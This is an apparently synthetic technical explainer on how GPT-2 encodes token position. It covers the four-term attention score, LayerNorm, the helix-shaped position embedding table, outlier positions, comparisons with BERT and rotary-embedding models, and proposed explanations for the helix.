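# Position embeddings and positional features in GPT-2, and which findings carry over to models with rotary embeddings

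## How GPT-2 receives the position of each token

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI published weights for four sizes of the model. The smallest, GPT-2 small, runs on an ordinary laptop, which is one reason it became a standard model to study in interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network built around attention, an operation that moves information between tokens.

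GPT-2 needs a separate signal for position because attention by itself does not account for the order of tokens. Attention uses the tokens' vectors to score each pair, then takes a weighted average, which is the same whatever the order of its terms. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) proves that shuffling the input vectors of a transformer layer only shuffles its outputs in the same way. "The cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" therefore produce the same collection of vectors, and no later layer can recover who chased whom. The proof assumes that every token can attend to every other. In GPT-2, tokens cannot attend to later ones, which provides a little information about order, but the last token of a sentence would still get the same output from first-layer attention if the tokens before it were rearranged.

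### The input

GPT-2 gets that signal by addition. The vector that enters the network for the token at position $i$ is

$$x_i = W_E[\text{token}_i] + W_{pos}[i]$$

Here $W_E$ is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and $W_{pos}$ has one row for each position, counted from 0. Each row of $W_{pos}$ is a position embedding. In the copy of OpenAI's code hosted on DagsHub, a single line looks up the token's row and the position's row and adds them.

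In GPT-2 small, $W_{pos}$ has 1,024 rows, one for each position, and each row has 768 numbers, which makes 786,432 learned numbers in total. That is about 2% of the size of the token table, which has 50,257 rows according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page. Both tables start as random noise, and training adjusts them to improve next-token prediction. Nothing in the set-up marks row 5 as the neighbour of rows 4 and 6, so any order among the rows in the finished model comes from training. OpenAI also used learned position embeddings in GPT-2's predecessor, described by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, where the original transformer had used fixed sine and cosine waves. A learned table has a fixed length, and GPT-2's ends at position 1,023, so the model cannot process more than 1,024 tokens at once.

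After the addition, position has no compartment of its own. The same 768 numbers carry the word and its place.

### The residual stream and the layers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of a transformer that most interpretability work now uses. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as $x_i$. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back. Anything added to the vector stays there unless a later layer adds its negative, so the position embedding remains available to every layer.

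GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered from 0, and each has two parts. The first is attention, which has 12 parallel heads. Each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three vectors of 64 numbers per token: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position $i$, the head computes a score for each source position $j$ by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and dividing by 8, the square root of 64. The causal mask then subtracts ten billion from the score of every position after $i$. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives the masked positions zero weight and the others positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the residual stream at $i$.

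The second part of a layer is a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each and projects the result back down to 768. Because the residual stream contains information about both the position and the word, the neurons receive both directly, and a neuron can learn to respond to position alone. Position information also enters the attention values, so a head that attends to position $j$ copies some of the position embedding $p_j$ along with information about the word.

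Researchers' findings often involve two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends mostly to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The head must attend back to the token that came after the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of that token (copying).

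Previous-token heads and induction heads work together. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Tanaka" and, a page later, reaches "Mrs" again. A previous-token head in an early layer has copied "Mrs" into the residual stream at "Tanaka". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" matches the key at "Tanaka", which now encodes that the preceding word was "Mrs". The head therefore attends to "Tanaka" and makes it the likely continuation. The induction head can find "Tanaka" by matching content, but the previous-token head needs position information because it attends one token back whatever the word is.

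### Four terms in one score

How position enters a score is easiest to see in layer 0, where the stream holds nothing except the sum of the two embeddings. Write $e_i$ for the token's vector and $p_i$ for the position embedding, and let $M$ be the product of the head's query and key matrices. Leaving aside the division by 8, the score is

$$(e_i+p_i)\,M\,(e_j+p_j)^T = e_iMe_j^T + e_iMp_j^T + p_iMe_j^T + p_iMp_j^T$$

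The first term, content-content, measures how well one token matches another. The content-position term depends on the current token and the source position, and the position-content term depends on the current position and the source token. The position-position term depends only on the two positions. A previous-token head could work using this last term alone, provided $p_iMp_j^T$ is much larger for $j = i-1$ than for any other source position.

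A small example with two-dimensional vectors illustrates the terms. The current token is at position 3, with $e_3 = (1, 0)$ and $p_3 = (0, 1)$. Positions 1 and 2 hold the same word, so $e_1 = e_2 = (1, 1)$, but their position vectors are $p_1 = (1, 0)$ and $p_2 = (0, 2)$. The matrix $M$ has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$.

| Term | Source at position 1 | Source at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| content-content | 3 | 3 |
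| content-position | 2 | 2 |
| position-content | 3 | 3 |
| position-position | 0 | 6 |
| total | 8 | 14 |

The position-position term makes the whole difference. After division by $\sqrt{2}$ (the vectors have two numbers here, not 64) and the softmax, position 2 gets 98.6% of the attention that goes to these two sources. But now put another word at position 2, with the vector $(1, -1)$. Its content-content term drops to 1 and its position-content term to −3, the total falls to 6, and position 1 wins. For a head to attend to the previous token reliably, its position-position term has to be large enough to survive swaps like this one. (GPT-2 also adds a constant bias to queries and keys. This contributes further terms, of which only those that depend on the source $j$ affect the softmax.)

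How much the two mixed terms matter in practice has to be measured. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, wrote out the same expansion for BERT, a transformer that attends in both directions and is trained to fill in missing words. They plotted the four terms for a batch of sentences, and the mixed ones looked nearly uniform. They then trained a version without the mixed terms, with separate matrices for words and positions, and the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 82.96 to 84.47. Some of that gain may come from the new version's different treatment of the special token at the start of the input. These results are for BERT, so GPT-2's heads would have to be examined separately.

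### What LayerNorm does to the split

The expansion above leaves out a step. Before each attention part and each MLP, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Most of this is harmless. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, so one can absorb it, together with the gain and the bias, into the matrices that come next. The division is the trouble, because the standard deviation belongs to the sum. Its square is

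$$\sigma^2(e+p) = \sigma^2(e) + \sigma^2(p) + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(e,p)$$

All four terms for a given pair are multiplied by the same factor, $1/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$, so the score is still a sum of four terms. But the position-position term is no longer purely positional, because its scale depends on the words at both positions. Suppose the position embedding at some source has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the word's vector. If the word's vector has variance 3, the standard deviation of the sum is 2. If it has variance 8, the standard deviation is 3, and the same position embedding contributes a third less to the score.

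After layer 0, the residual stream also contains the outputs of attention heads and MLPs, which depend on both token and position, so there is no separate $p_i$ to extract. Researchers instead average the stream at each position over many texts to average out the effect of individual tokens, and treat the part that varies with position as the positional component.

### The rotary alternative

Newer models mostly handle position differently from GPT-2. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes rotary embedding (RoPE) as a core component of modern transformers. Jianlin Su developed the scheme in 2021, and EleutherAI, an open research group, tested it and published an explanation in English the same year. In the group's runs with models about the size of GPT-2 small, validation loss was 2.759 with rotary embeddings and 2.809 with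 learned position embeddings. At 1.4 billion parameters, the losses were 2.173 and 2.240.

A rotary model adds nothing at the input. Inside each head it groups the numbers of the query and the key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. A dot product depends only on the angle between two vectors and on their lengths, so when both vectors turn, only the difference between the turns matters. The score becomes

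$$q_i^T\,R(i-j)\,k_j$$

where $R(i-j)$ turns each pair in the key back by $i-j$ steps. If a step is 30 degrees, a query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and a key at position 4 by 120, which leaves 30 between them, exactly as for positions 105 and 104. Each pair has its own step size. With heads of 64 numbers and EleutherAI's settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest needs some 47,000 tokens for a full circle. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, the rotation leaves the length of the vectors unchanged.

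A rotary model uses the rotated queries and keys only to compute the attention weights. In the equations in *Translution* (2025), the input is the token's vector without a position embedding, and the values are computed from it without rotation. So no position vector is added to the residual stream. If the word "bank" appears at positions 5 and 500, the two vectors entering layer 0 differ by $p_5 - p_{500}$ in GPT-2 but are identical in a rotary model, which has to apply the rotation again in every layer. Rotary models still pick up some position information in the residual stream, for instance because the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. The four-term expansion has no counterpart in rotary models because there is no $p$ to multiply out.

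GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream, which affects how well findings about it apply to other models. Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in small models that kept position out of the residual stream by adding it only to the inputs of queries and keys, so the basic circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head doesn't need position in the stream. They also noted that a model with position embeddings can build an induction head in a second way, in which heads copy position embeddings between tokens and use them to find where to attend. GPT-2 and a rotary model could therefore produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. Whether a finding about GPT-2 carries over may depend on whether it needs position to be in the residual stream.

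### Two tools

Much of the evidence on that question comes from two methods of simplifying vectors. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on vectors recorded from inside a model. It rewrites each vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a list of many thousands. The encoder computes activations $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. In the classic version, training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k |f_k|$, which penalises both errors in the copy and the total size of the activations. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for something a person can recognise, which is often but not always true. If position makes up part of $x$, an accurate copy has to include it, so one would expect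 some features to represent position. A positional feature is one whose activation depends on position and hardly at all on the token.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of points and finds the direction in which they spread out most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. When a few directions account for most of the spread, one can plot the points along those directions with little loss. The 1,024 rows of $W_{pos}$ are points in 768 dimensions, and a PCA plot shows them in order along a helix, which gave the post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* its title.

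## The shape of the position embeddings, read from the weights

OpenAI published $W_{pos}$ with GPT-2's other weights, so anyone can study it without running the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) points out that for rotary models, researchers have to estimate the positional information from recorded activations.

### Single channels

Each column of $W_{pos}$, or channel, holds the values of one of the 768 embedding dimensions at all 1,024 positions. In most channels of GPT-2 small, the value hardly changes, so positions 40 and 900 add nearly the same amount. A minority of active channels vary a lot, and they form a distinct cluster when each channel's standard deviation across positions is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

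The values in an active channel trace a smooth wave, somewhere between a sine wave and a triangle wave. Many of these waves complete about two cycles over the 1,024 positions, starting at different points in the cycle. Other active channels are closer to a straight slope. The number of active channels depends on how they are counted. The main directions of variation are concentrated in about 40 of them, while a count by eye from a heat map gives about 200, the second hundred much fainter than the first.

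It is a little odd that position favours particular channels, because attention and the MLPs multiply the whole vector by learned matrices and could use a direction that mixes all 768 channels just as well as a single channel. LayerNorm, however, multiplies each channel by its own gain, so if position occupies only some of the channels, the gains can turn it up or down relative to the words. In layer 0 they turn it down, with lower gains in the position-heavy channels than elsewhere, while in later layers only a few channels have unusual gains. Layer 0 may still use position, because the query and key matrices come right after the gains, and large weights there can offset small gains.

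### The helix

The waves in the separate channels are projections of a single helix, which PCA reveals. In GPT-2 small, three directions account for about 90% of the variance. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) traced the pattern across six principal components in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, and credited Adam Scherlis and Adam Yedidia with describing it earlier.

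The helix also appears in models larger than GPT-2 Small. The nine versions of GPT-2 compared here are OpenAI's four sizes and five models that a Stanford group trained on OpenWebText, an open imitation of OpenAI's training data. Eight show a clear helix, while the plot for GPT-2 XL, the largest, is only loosely helical. The Stanford curves are shakier and have more loops than OpenAI's, and three directions capture less of their variance. Some difference in training must explain this, but the data is only one candidate.

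GPT-2 small's position embeddings are unusually concentrated, with 90% of their variance in three directions. In *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) ran PCA on the position embeddings of twelve models, four versions of BERT and eight of its more compact relative ALBERT. The top three directions held between 23% and 28% of the variance in the BERT models and between 27% and 50% in the ALBERT models, compared with 28% for the fixed sine and cosine waves of the original transformer.

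The general shape is similar, though. Wennberg and Henter's leading components were smooth waves that came in pairs of similar frequency, like the sine and cosine that together describe motion around a circle. In one ALBERT model the strongest frequencies made 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. That model represents position with several rotations at different speeds, whereas one slow rotation and a straight axis account for most of the variance in GPT-2 small. Word embeddings need many more components than position embeddings. In BERT, it took 7 to 10 components to reach half the variance of the position embeddings and 164 to 238 to reach half the variance of the word embeddings.

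### An idealised helix

A simplified helix shows what this shape does to the similarity between positions. Put position $t$ at

$$p_t = (R\cos\omega t,\; R\sin\omega t,\; ct)$$

The first two coordinates go around a circle of radius $R$, turning by the angle $\omega$ at each position, and the third climbs by $c$. A channel of the full table is then a weighted sum of the three coordinates:

$$a_k\cos\omega t + b_k\sin\omega t + d_k t$$

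A cosine and a sine of the same frequency add up to a single wave of that frequency with a shifted starting point, or phase. The channels would therefore share a period and differ in phase, strength and slope, as the active channels of GPT-2 small roughly do.

To compare two positions $s$ and $t$, multiply the coordinates and add:

$$p_s\cdot p_t = R^2(\cos\omega s\cos\omega t + \sin\omega s\sin\omega t) + c^2st = R^2\cos\omega(s-t) + c^2st$$

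In the dot product of two position embeddings, the circle contributes a term that depends only on the distance between the positions. The axis contributes a term that grows with both positions, so the dot product for a given distance is somewhat larger late in a text than early on.

This example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured from GPT-2. Let $R = 10$ and $c = 0.01$, with one full turn every 512 positions, so $\omega$ is about 0.7 degrees. For positions 500 and 501, the circle contributes 99.992 to the dot product and the axis contributes 25.05, for a total of 125.04. Both vectors are about 11.18 long, so their cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths) is 0.99994. The points are 0.12 apart, about 1% of their distance from the origin. Neighbours are almost identical because one step is only 1/512 of a turn.

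Over longer distances the similarity oscillates. Starting from position 100:

| Second position | Distance | Circle term | Axis term | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 99.99 | 1.01 | 0.9999 |
| 228 | 128 | 0 | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| 356 | 256 | −100 | 3.56 | −0.90 |
| 484 | 384 | 0 | 4.84 | 0.04 |
| 612 | 512 | 100 | 6.12 | 0.90 |

Position 356 is half a turn from position 100. Position 612 is a full turn from position 100, so their vectors are similar again even though they are 512 tokens apart. If the curve were a plain circle, the two vectors would be identical, and no layer could distinguish the positions from their embeddings. The curve also rises along its axis, which separates the two vectors by 5.12.

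### Positions that do not fit

Position 0 lies so far from the helix that the usual plots omit it, and position 1,023 is also an outlier. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports the variance of the numbers within each row of GPT-2 small's position embedding matrix. The variance is nearly constant for most positions, but far higher at position 0 and far lower at position 1,023.

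They suspect that the embedding for the last position, 1,023, lacked training. If a training text stops at GPT-2's limit, the model has no next token to predict at that position, and the causal mask keeps earlier positions from attending to it. The embedding would then have no effect on the training loss and would stay close to its small random starting values. The attention scores are consistent with this. Kamoda and colleagues computed the position-position term in head 0 of layer 0 for the last five query positions, leaving out LayerNorm. The curves for positions 1,019 to 1,022 largely overlap, while the curve for 1,023 is flat around zero.

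Wennberg and Henter also found outliers at both ends in ALBERT, but probably for a different reason. ALBERT always puts one special token at the first position and another at the last. The model receives only the sum of the token and position embeddings, so adding any vector to the position embedding and subtracting it from the special token's embedding would leave that sum unchanged. Training therefore puts no pressure on these rows to stay on the curve. GPT-2 has no special token tied to its last position, so this can't explain position 1,023. It could explain position 0 only if the same token had always been there during training.

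The large vector at position 0 affects attention through LayerNorm. In layer 0 the first token's raw positional score is negative, and dividing it by a large standard deviation brings it closer to zero. For example, if positions 0 and 1 both have a raw score of −12 but their standard deviations are 4 and 1, the scores become −3 and −12, and the softmax strongly favours position 0. Kamoda and colleagues propose this as a source of the attention sink, the large share of attention that many heads give to the first token, whatever that token is. In heads that strongly prefer recent tokens, the scores of nearby tokens can still outweigh the first token's score once the text is long enough.

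The first 100 or so positions deviate more mildly. In OpenAI's models, they make the early end of the helix look frayed, and without them the best three directions account for substantially more of the remaining variance. PCA on the first 100 positions alone finds different directions, along which the earliest positions are widely spaced. OpenAI's models seem to distinguish positions 3 and 4 more sharply than positions 603 and 604. For the Stanford models, leaving out the early positions makes very little difference.

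### How words and positions share the vector

GPT-2's code doesn't reserve any directions for position, but training has come close to doing so. A singular value decomposition shows this. It is like PCA without subtracting the mean, and it ranks directions by how much of a table's total size lies along them. About 30 of the 768 directions capture the position table, $W_{pos}$, very well, while the token table spreads over many more.

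We can test whether token and position embeddings interfere by measuring what fraction of the squared length of each direction in the token table falls inside the 30-dimensional position space. For an unrelated direction, the expected fraction is 30/768, or about 4%. The fraction is high for the least important token directions and low for the important ones, so token embeddings vary mostly along directions that position embeddings barely use. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the highest cosine similarity between a token embedding and a position embedding is 0.15.

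At the other end of the ranking, a few of the most important token directions also overlap slightly with position. The average token vector may be the reason. In the position-heavy channels, token embeddings vary less from word to word than they do elsewhere, but their average is far from zero. The first direction of the token table points almost exactly along the average token vector, so it would overlap somewhat with position even if words hardly differed in those channels. Because all words share this average, it does little to obscure the position signal. It is unclear why the average is so far from zero in these channels.

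In GPT-2 small, the position and token spaces also nearly use separate channels, which does not follow from their being at right angles. The leading position directions concentrate on about 40 channels. Those channels are roughly reserved for position, as if the designers had appended a short position vector to the word's vector instead of adding a long one, though the token table still has some variance in them.

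The weights of layer 0 match this division. The query and key matrices overlap with the first few position directions far more than chance would produce, and they also overlap strongly with the main token directions. The MLP's input weights overlap with the main token directions but hardly at all with the main position directions. So attention can readily use position, while the MLP mostly responds to a token the same way at any position. But the overlap is measured across all 3,072 MLP neurons together, so a few that respond to position would barely affect it.

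### Reading the position back

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, tested how easily the position can be recovered from the embedding, since a curve that looks orderly in a plot can still be hard for a network to use. They fitted a linear regression to predict the position from the embedding's 768 numbers and tested it on embeddings left out of the fit. They used only the first 512 positions of GPT-2 so they could compare it with BERT and RoBERTa (a BERT-style model with a revised training procedure). In a second test, they used logistic regression to predict which of two embeddings came from the later position.

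| Position embeddings | Average error in position | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| Fixed sine and cosine waves | 0.0 | 5.08% |

A linear regression can recover the position from GPT-2's position embeddings to within about one token, probably because they form a helix whose height increases steadily with position. A circle alone would not allow this over a full turn, because every height on it occurs twice. The test isn't very demanding, since the curve is smooth and the regression can interpolate from nearby positions. But the regression had 768 inputs and only about 400 examples to learn from, which would normally invite overfitting, and more flexible models did worse on the held-out positions. The embeddings must vary very regularly with position for a linear regression to do well under those conditions.

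Wang and Chen attribute the difference between GPT-2 and the other two models to the training task. BERT and RoBERTa can use the text on both sides of a masked word, so nearby words may be enough to predict it, whereas GPT-2 has only the left context. The task can't explain everything, since RoBERTa has the same task as BERT and does far better than BERT. Part of BERT's error probably comes from its training schedule, which used texts of 128 tokens before moving on to 512. Its embeddings show a visible break at position 128. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with BERT's smaller batches, the embeddings resembled BERT's but had no break, so batch size seems to matter too.

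They also trained new 12-layer language models that started from the ready-made tables, and multiplied each position index by four, so that consecutive tokens received rows 0, 4, 8 and so on. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) went from 25.83 to 25.74 with GPT-2's table and from 12.45 to 323.12 with BERT's. Every fourth point of an evenly spaced helix forms another evenly spaced helix with larger steps, which would explain why the change did no harm with GPT-2's table. However, the models with GPT-2's table also had a causal mask, which may explain the result as much as the helix does.

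### Other models with learned position embeddings

If training a transformer with a table of position embeddings were enough to produce a helix, other models with such a table should have one too. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, checked several model families by plotting cosine similarity against distance. A dominant rotation should appear in these plots as a regular wave, as in the idealised example. All sizes of GPT-2 show this wave.

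Other models show this pattern less consistently. Of the five sizes of OPT, a family trained on general text, that Luo and Love examined, only the 350-million-parameter model resembles GPT-2. The 125-million model and the three larger ones lack the periodic structure. In Galactica, which was trained on academic papers, the 125-million and 1.3-billion models are periodic, while in the 6.7-billion model similarity comes closer to a simple decline with distance. CodeParrot uses GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code. Its small version has a periodic pattern that differs from GPT-2's, and its large version differs from both the small one and the GPT-2 of the same size.

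Luo and Love studied models with the same architecture as GPT-2 small but trained on neuroscience articles, with the tokens in forward, backward or permuted order. The similarity between position embeddings in these models declines weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, dips below zero and returns to zero. A single strong rotation would make it rise above zero again. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee a helix, and the amount or kind of training must play a part.

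Luo and Love think the waves are unlikely to reflect the structure of text, such as the typical length of a paragraph, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They leave open whether the waves help the models or are an accident of training.

Smoothness appears to be the more common property. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained an 89-million-parameter model with 256 positions on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recorded the position embeddings during training. Nearby positions developed correlated values, and similarity fell with distance, but individual channels were noisy and far from clean sine waves. The run lasted only two passes through a narrow data set, so a regular curve might have formed with more training.

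### From shape to attention

A table of embeddings shows what information is available to the layers, but not how they use it. Kamoda and colleagues went further, still without running the model, by combining the embeddings with the query and key weights of layer 0. They also included the query bias, which adds two terms to the four-term expansion, one that depends on the source token and one that depends on the source position.

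This last term rises almost linearly with the source position in heads 1 and 7, the two that Kamoda and colleagues discuss. The mask excludes tokens after the current one, so later sources are closer to it and a rising slope favours recent tokens. The position-position term is wavy and is also high for nearby sources. In the idealised helix, the dot product with a constant query can give the height along the axis, and the dot product with a query that turns with its own position gives the cosine. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, nearly all the weight went to the last few tokens and the waves practically vanished.

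They then compared this prediction with actual attention from position 500, averaged over texts from OpenWebText. Head 7 behaved much as predicted. Head 1 attended mostly to the current token, because its content-content term is very large when two tokens are identical and outweighs the positional preference. The positional mechanism in head 1 is real but has little influence on what the head does, which would not be clear from the positional terms alone.

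Kamoda and colleagues also tested the mixed terms (content-position and position-content), which Ke and colleagues had found to be nearly uniform in BERT. They removed one term at a time from the scores of heads 1 and 7 and measured how much the attention weights changed. Removing either mixed term changed the weights less than removing the other terms did, so words and positions affect attention largely separately in these two heads, except that LayerNorm divides both by the same number.

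Variance is also a poor guide to importance. The large circle in the idealised example has a radius of 10, and moving one position away lowers its dot product by only 0.0075. A second circle with a radius of 1 that turns once every eight positions would have a hundredth of the variance, but moving one position away would lower its dot product by 0.29, almost 39 times as much. A head that has to pick out the previous token could depend on such a component, and a plot of the top three directions would not show it. The leading directions of GPT-2's table include waves of several frequencies, and the curves in the single channels have small, rapid variations that could be noise or useful detail.

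Only changing the position embedding table and measuring the loss can show whether the faint channels, or the fuzz within the strong ones, affect the model's predictions. In a crude version of this test, $W_{pos}$ is set to zero in all but its 60 strongest channels. GPT-2 small then predicts text almost as well as before, so the faint channels are nearly dispensable. Testing the fuzz would take a separate experiment, such as smoothing each curve and measuring the loss again.

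## Proposed explanations of the helix

The helix emerged in training, not by design, and nobody has fully explained why. Some proposals attribute it to the usefulness of relative distance, others to limits on vector length or to the statistics of text. A more sceptical proposal is that the waves are an artifact of PCA, which produces them from almost any smooth curve. We can check these proposals against the position embeddings of GPT-2 small, which have a straight axis, a slow rotation, waves of about two cycles in single channels, and about 90% of their variance in three directions.

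### Relative distance

The distance between two words in a text usually matters more than their absolute positions. Suppose training makes the position embeddings reflect this, so that the dot product of two of them depends only on the offset: $p_s\cdot p_t = g(s-t)$. The matrix $P = W_{pos}W_{pos}^T$, whose entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is $p_s\cdot p_t$, is then constant along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix.

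Waves are close to being eigenvectors of such a matrix, which means that multiplying a wave by $P$ only rescales it. With $e^{i\omega t}$ as shorthand for a cosine and a sine of frequency $\omega$, and with $m = s-t$,

$$\sum_t g(s-t)\,e^{i\omega t} = e^{i\omega s}\sum_m g(m)\,e^{-i\omega m} = \hat g(\omega)\,e^{i\omega s}$$

The factor $\hat g(\omega)$ measures how strong the frequency $\omega$ is in $g$. Since $g$ has the same value for an offset and its negative, the cosine and sine get the same factor and form a pair. The calculation is exact if positions wrap around, with position 0 following the last one. GPT-2's positions have two ends, which cut the sum short, so the waves are only approximate eigenvectors. The approximation is worst for the lowest frequencies.

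PCA finds these waves. Along the pair with frequency $\omega$, position $t$ has coordinates proportional to $\sqrt{\hat g(\omega)}\cos\omega t$ and $\sqrt{\hat g(\omega)}\sin\omega t$, which trace a circle as $t$ increases. Position embeddings with a Toeplitz $P$ therefore combine circles, and $g$ determines the size of each one.

Some trained models come close to this. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, plotted $P$ for a series of BERT-style models and found that the constant diagonals were clearer in the newer, better-performing ones. The best-fitting Toeplitz matrix explained more of the variance in $P$ for ALBERT's second version, which had trained for longer, than for its first. When the two researchers replaced every word with the average word vector, the attention scores in ALBERT's first layer also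 depended mostly on the offset.

In another experiment, they replaced the position embeddings in a trained ALBERT with a learned function of the offset in each head. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 78.8 with no position information, 81.6 with the offset function and 83.8 with its original embeddings. The offset alone recovers more than half of the loss, although they fine-tuned this model rather than training it from scratch.

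But these models are bidirectional, and a Toeplitz matrix doesn't require a helix. The ALBERT model that combines several rotations at different speeds fits the prediction equally well, as does the fixed sine and cosine encoding, whose $P$ is exactly Toeplitz. According to *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023), that encoding is less smooth and less concentrated in low frequencies than the positional component of trained models.

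A rotation suits attention because a head's matrix $M$ can apply a rotation of its own. If $M$ turns the circle by $N$ steps, the position-position term is

$$p_s\,M\,p_t^T = R^2\cos\omega(s-t-N)$$

This is largest at $t = s-N$ for any $s$, so the same matrix can be used to look back $N$ tokens from anywhere in the text (with an equal peak a full turn earlier, if the text is that long). No such matrix exists if the positions lie on a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains why for another quantity, the number of characters in a line of text, studied in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the model stored each count as a single number, a dot product could only multiply two counts, and the result would have no peak at a chosen difference.

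The dot products of a helix are not quite Toeplitz, because the axis contributes a term that grows with both positions. The distances between its points, however, depend on the offset alone:

$$|p_s-p_t|^2 = 2R^2\bigl(1-\cos\omega(s-t)\bigr) + c^2(s-t)^2$$

Conversely, if distances depend only on the offset, points 0 to 1,022 form the same shape as points 1 to 1,023. A single rigid motion therefore carries every point to the next, and repeating it generates the whole curve. Mirror reflections aside, a rigid motion consists of rotations in separate planes and a shift along a direction that the rotations leave fixed. In three dimensions, it can generate only a straight line, a circle or a helix. This is probably the best reason to expect a helix, but it assumes that the curve lies in three dimensions.

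The axis has a separate use in a model with a causal mask. A constant query along the axis would give the source at position $t$ a score of $at$. For a query at position $s$, this score equals $as - a(s-t)$. The term $as$ is the same for every source and cancels in the softmax, so the attention weight falls off with the distance $s-t$ at the same rate everywhere in the text. The almost linear term that Kamoda and colleagues found in heads 1 and 7 has this effect. In BERT and ALBERT, which have no causal mask, the same slope would draw attention to the end of the text, so a straight axis is less useful in those models.

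### Limited length

A straight line would also keep all positions distinct, but it would have to be very long. In the idealised helix from the previous section, neighbouring points are 0.123 apart. With the same spacing, a straight line of 1,024 positions would be 126 units long, and its ends would be 63 units from the centre. No point in the helix is more than 11.2 units from the centre.

LayerNorm makes a long line even less useful because it divides each vector by a measure of its size, preserving mainly its direction. A line through the origin has only two directions, and although a line that misses the origin has more, Gurnee and colleagues point out that they span at most half a turn, so distant points crowd together. Bending the line into a circle keeps the points apart with vectors of equal length. Shifting successive turns along an extra dimension then separates them, which gives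 a helix.

Gurnee and colleagues simulated a related process by placing 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with forces pulling each point towards its six nearest neighbours on either side and pushing it away from all others. The points settled into a rippled curve, on which the similarity between two points falls, rises and falls again as the distance between them along the curve grows. A narrower zone of attraction or more dimensions produced more ripples. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts on a curve of this kind, which looks like a helix in its first three principal components. Gurnee and colleagues cite GPT-2's position embeddings as one of the earliest known cases.

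The comparison fits GPT-2 less well in one respect. Two slow turns over 1,024 positions correspond to a wide zone of attraction. In the idealised helix, similarity takes about 128 tokens to fall to zero, so it does not help distinguish the previous token from the one before it. If training bent the curve to keep neighbours distinct, one would expect it to bend much more. The fainter, faster waves may separate neighbours, but then the need to separate them explains those waves better than it explains the large helix.

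Gibson offers a different reason for limiting length. In GPT-2 small, medium and large, the lengths of the position embeddings vary only moderately after about the first 100 positions. This matters because of LayerNorm's division: a change in the position embedding's length would change how strongly the word comes through. Gibson approximates that length in two steps:

$$|W_E[t]+W_{pos}[i]| \approx \sqrt{|W_E[t]|^2+|W_{pos}[i]|^2} \approx \sqrt{|W_E[t]|^2+C^2}$$

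Here $t$ is the token and $i$ the position. The first step treats the two vectors as perpendicular, which they nearly are. The second replaces the position embedding's length with a constant $C$, so $i$ drops out. For example, a word vector of length 3 and a position embedding of length 4 give a sum of length 5, and the division shrinks the word vector to length 0.6. If the position embedding at a later position had length 8, the sum would have length 8.5, and the same word vector would shrink to 0.35. With a constant $C$, the word vector has the same length after the division at every position.

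The formula removes only half of the entanglement, since the strength of the position signal still varies from word to word.

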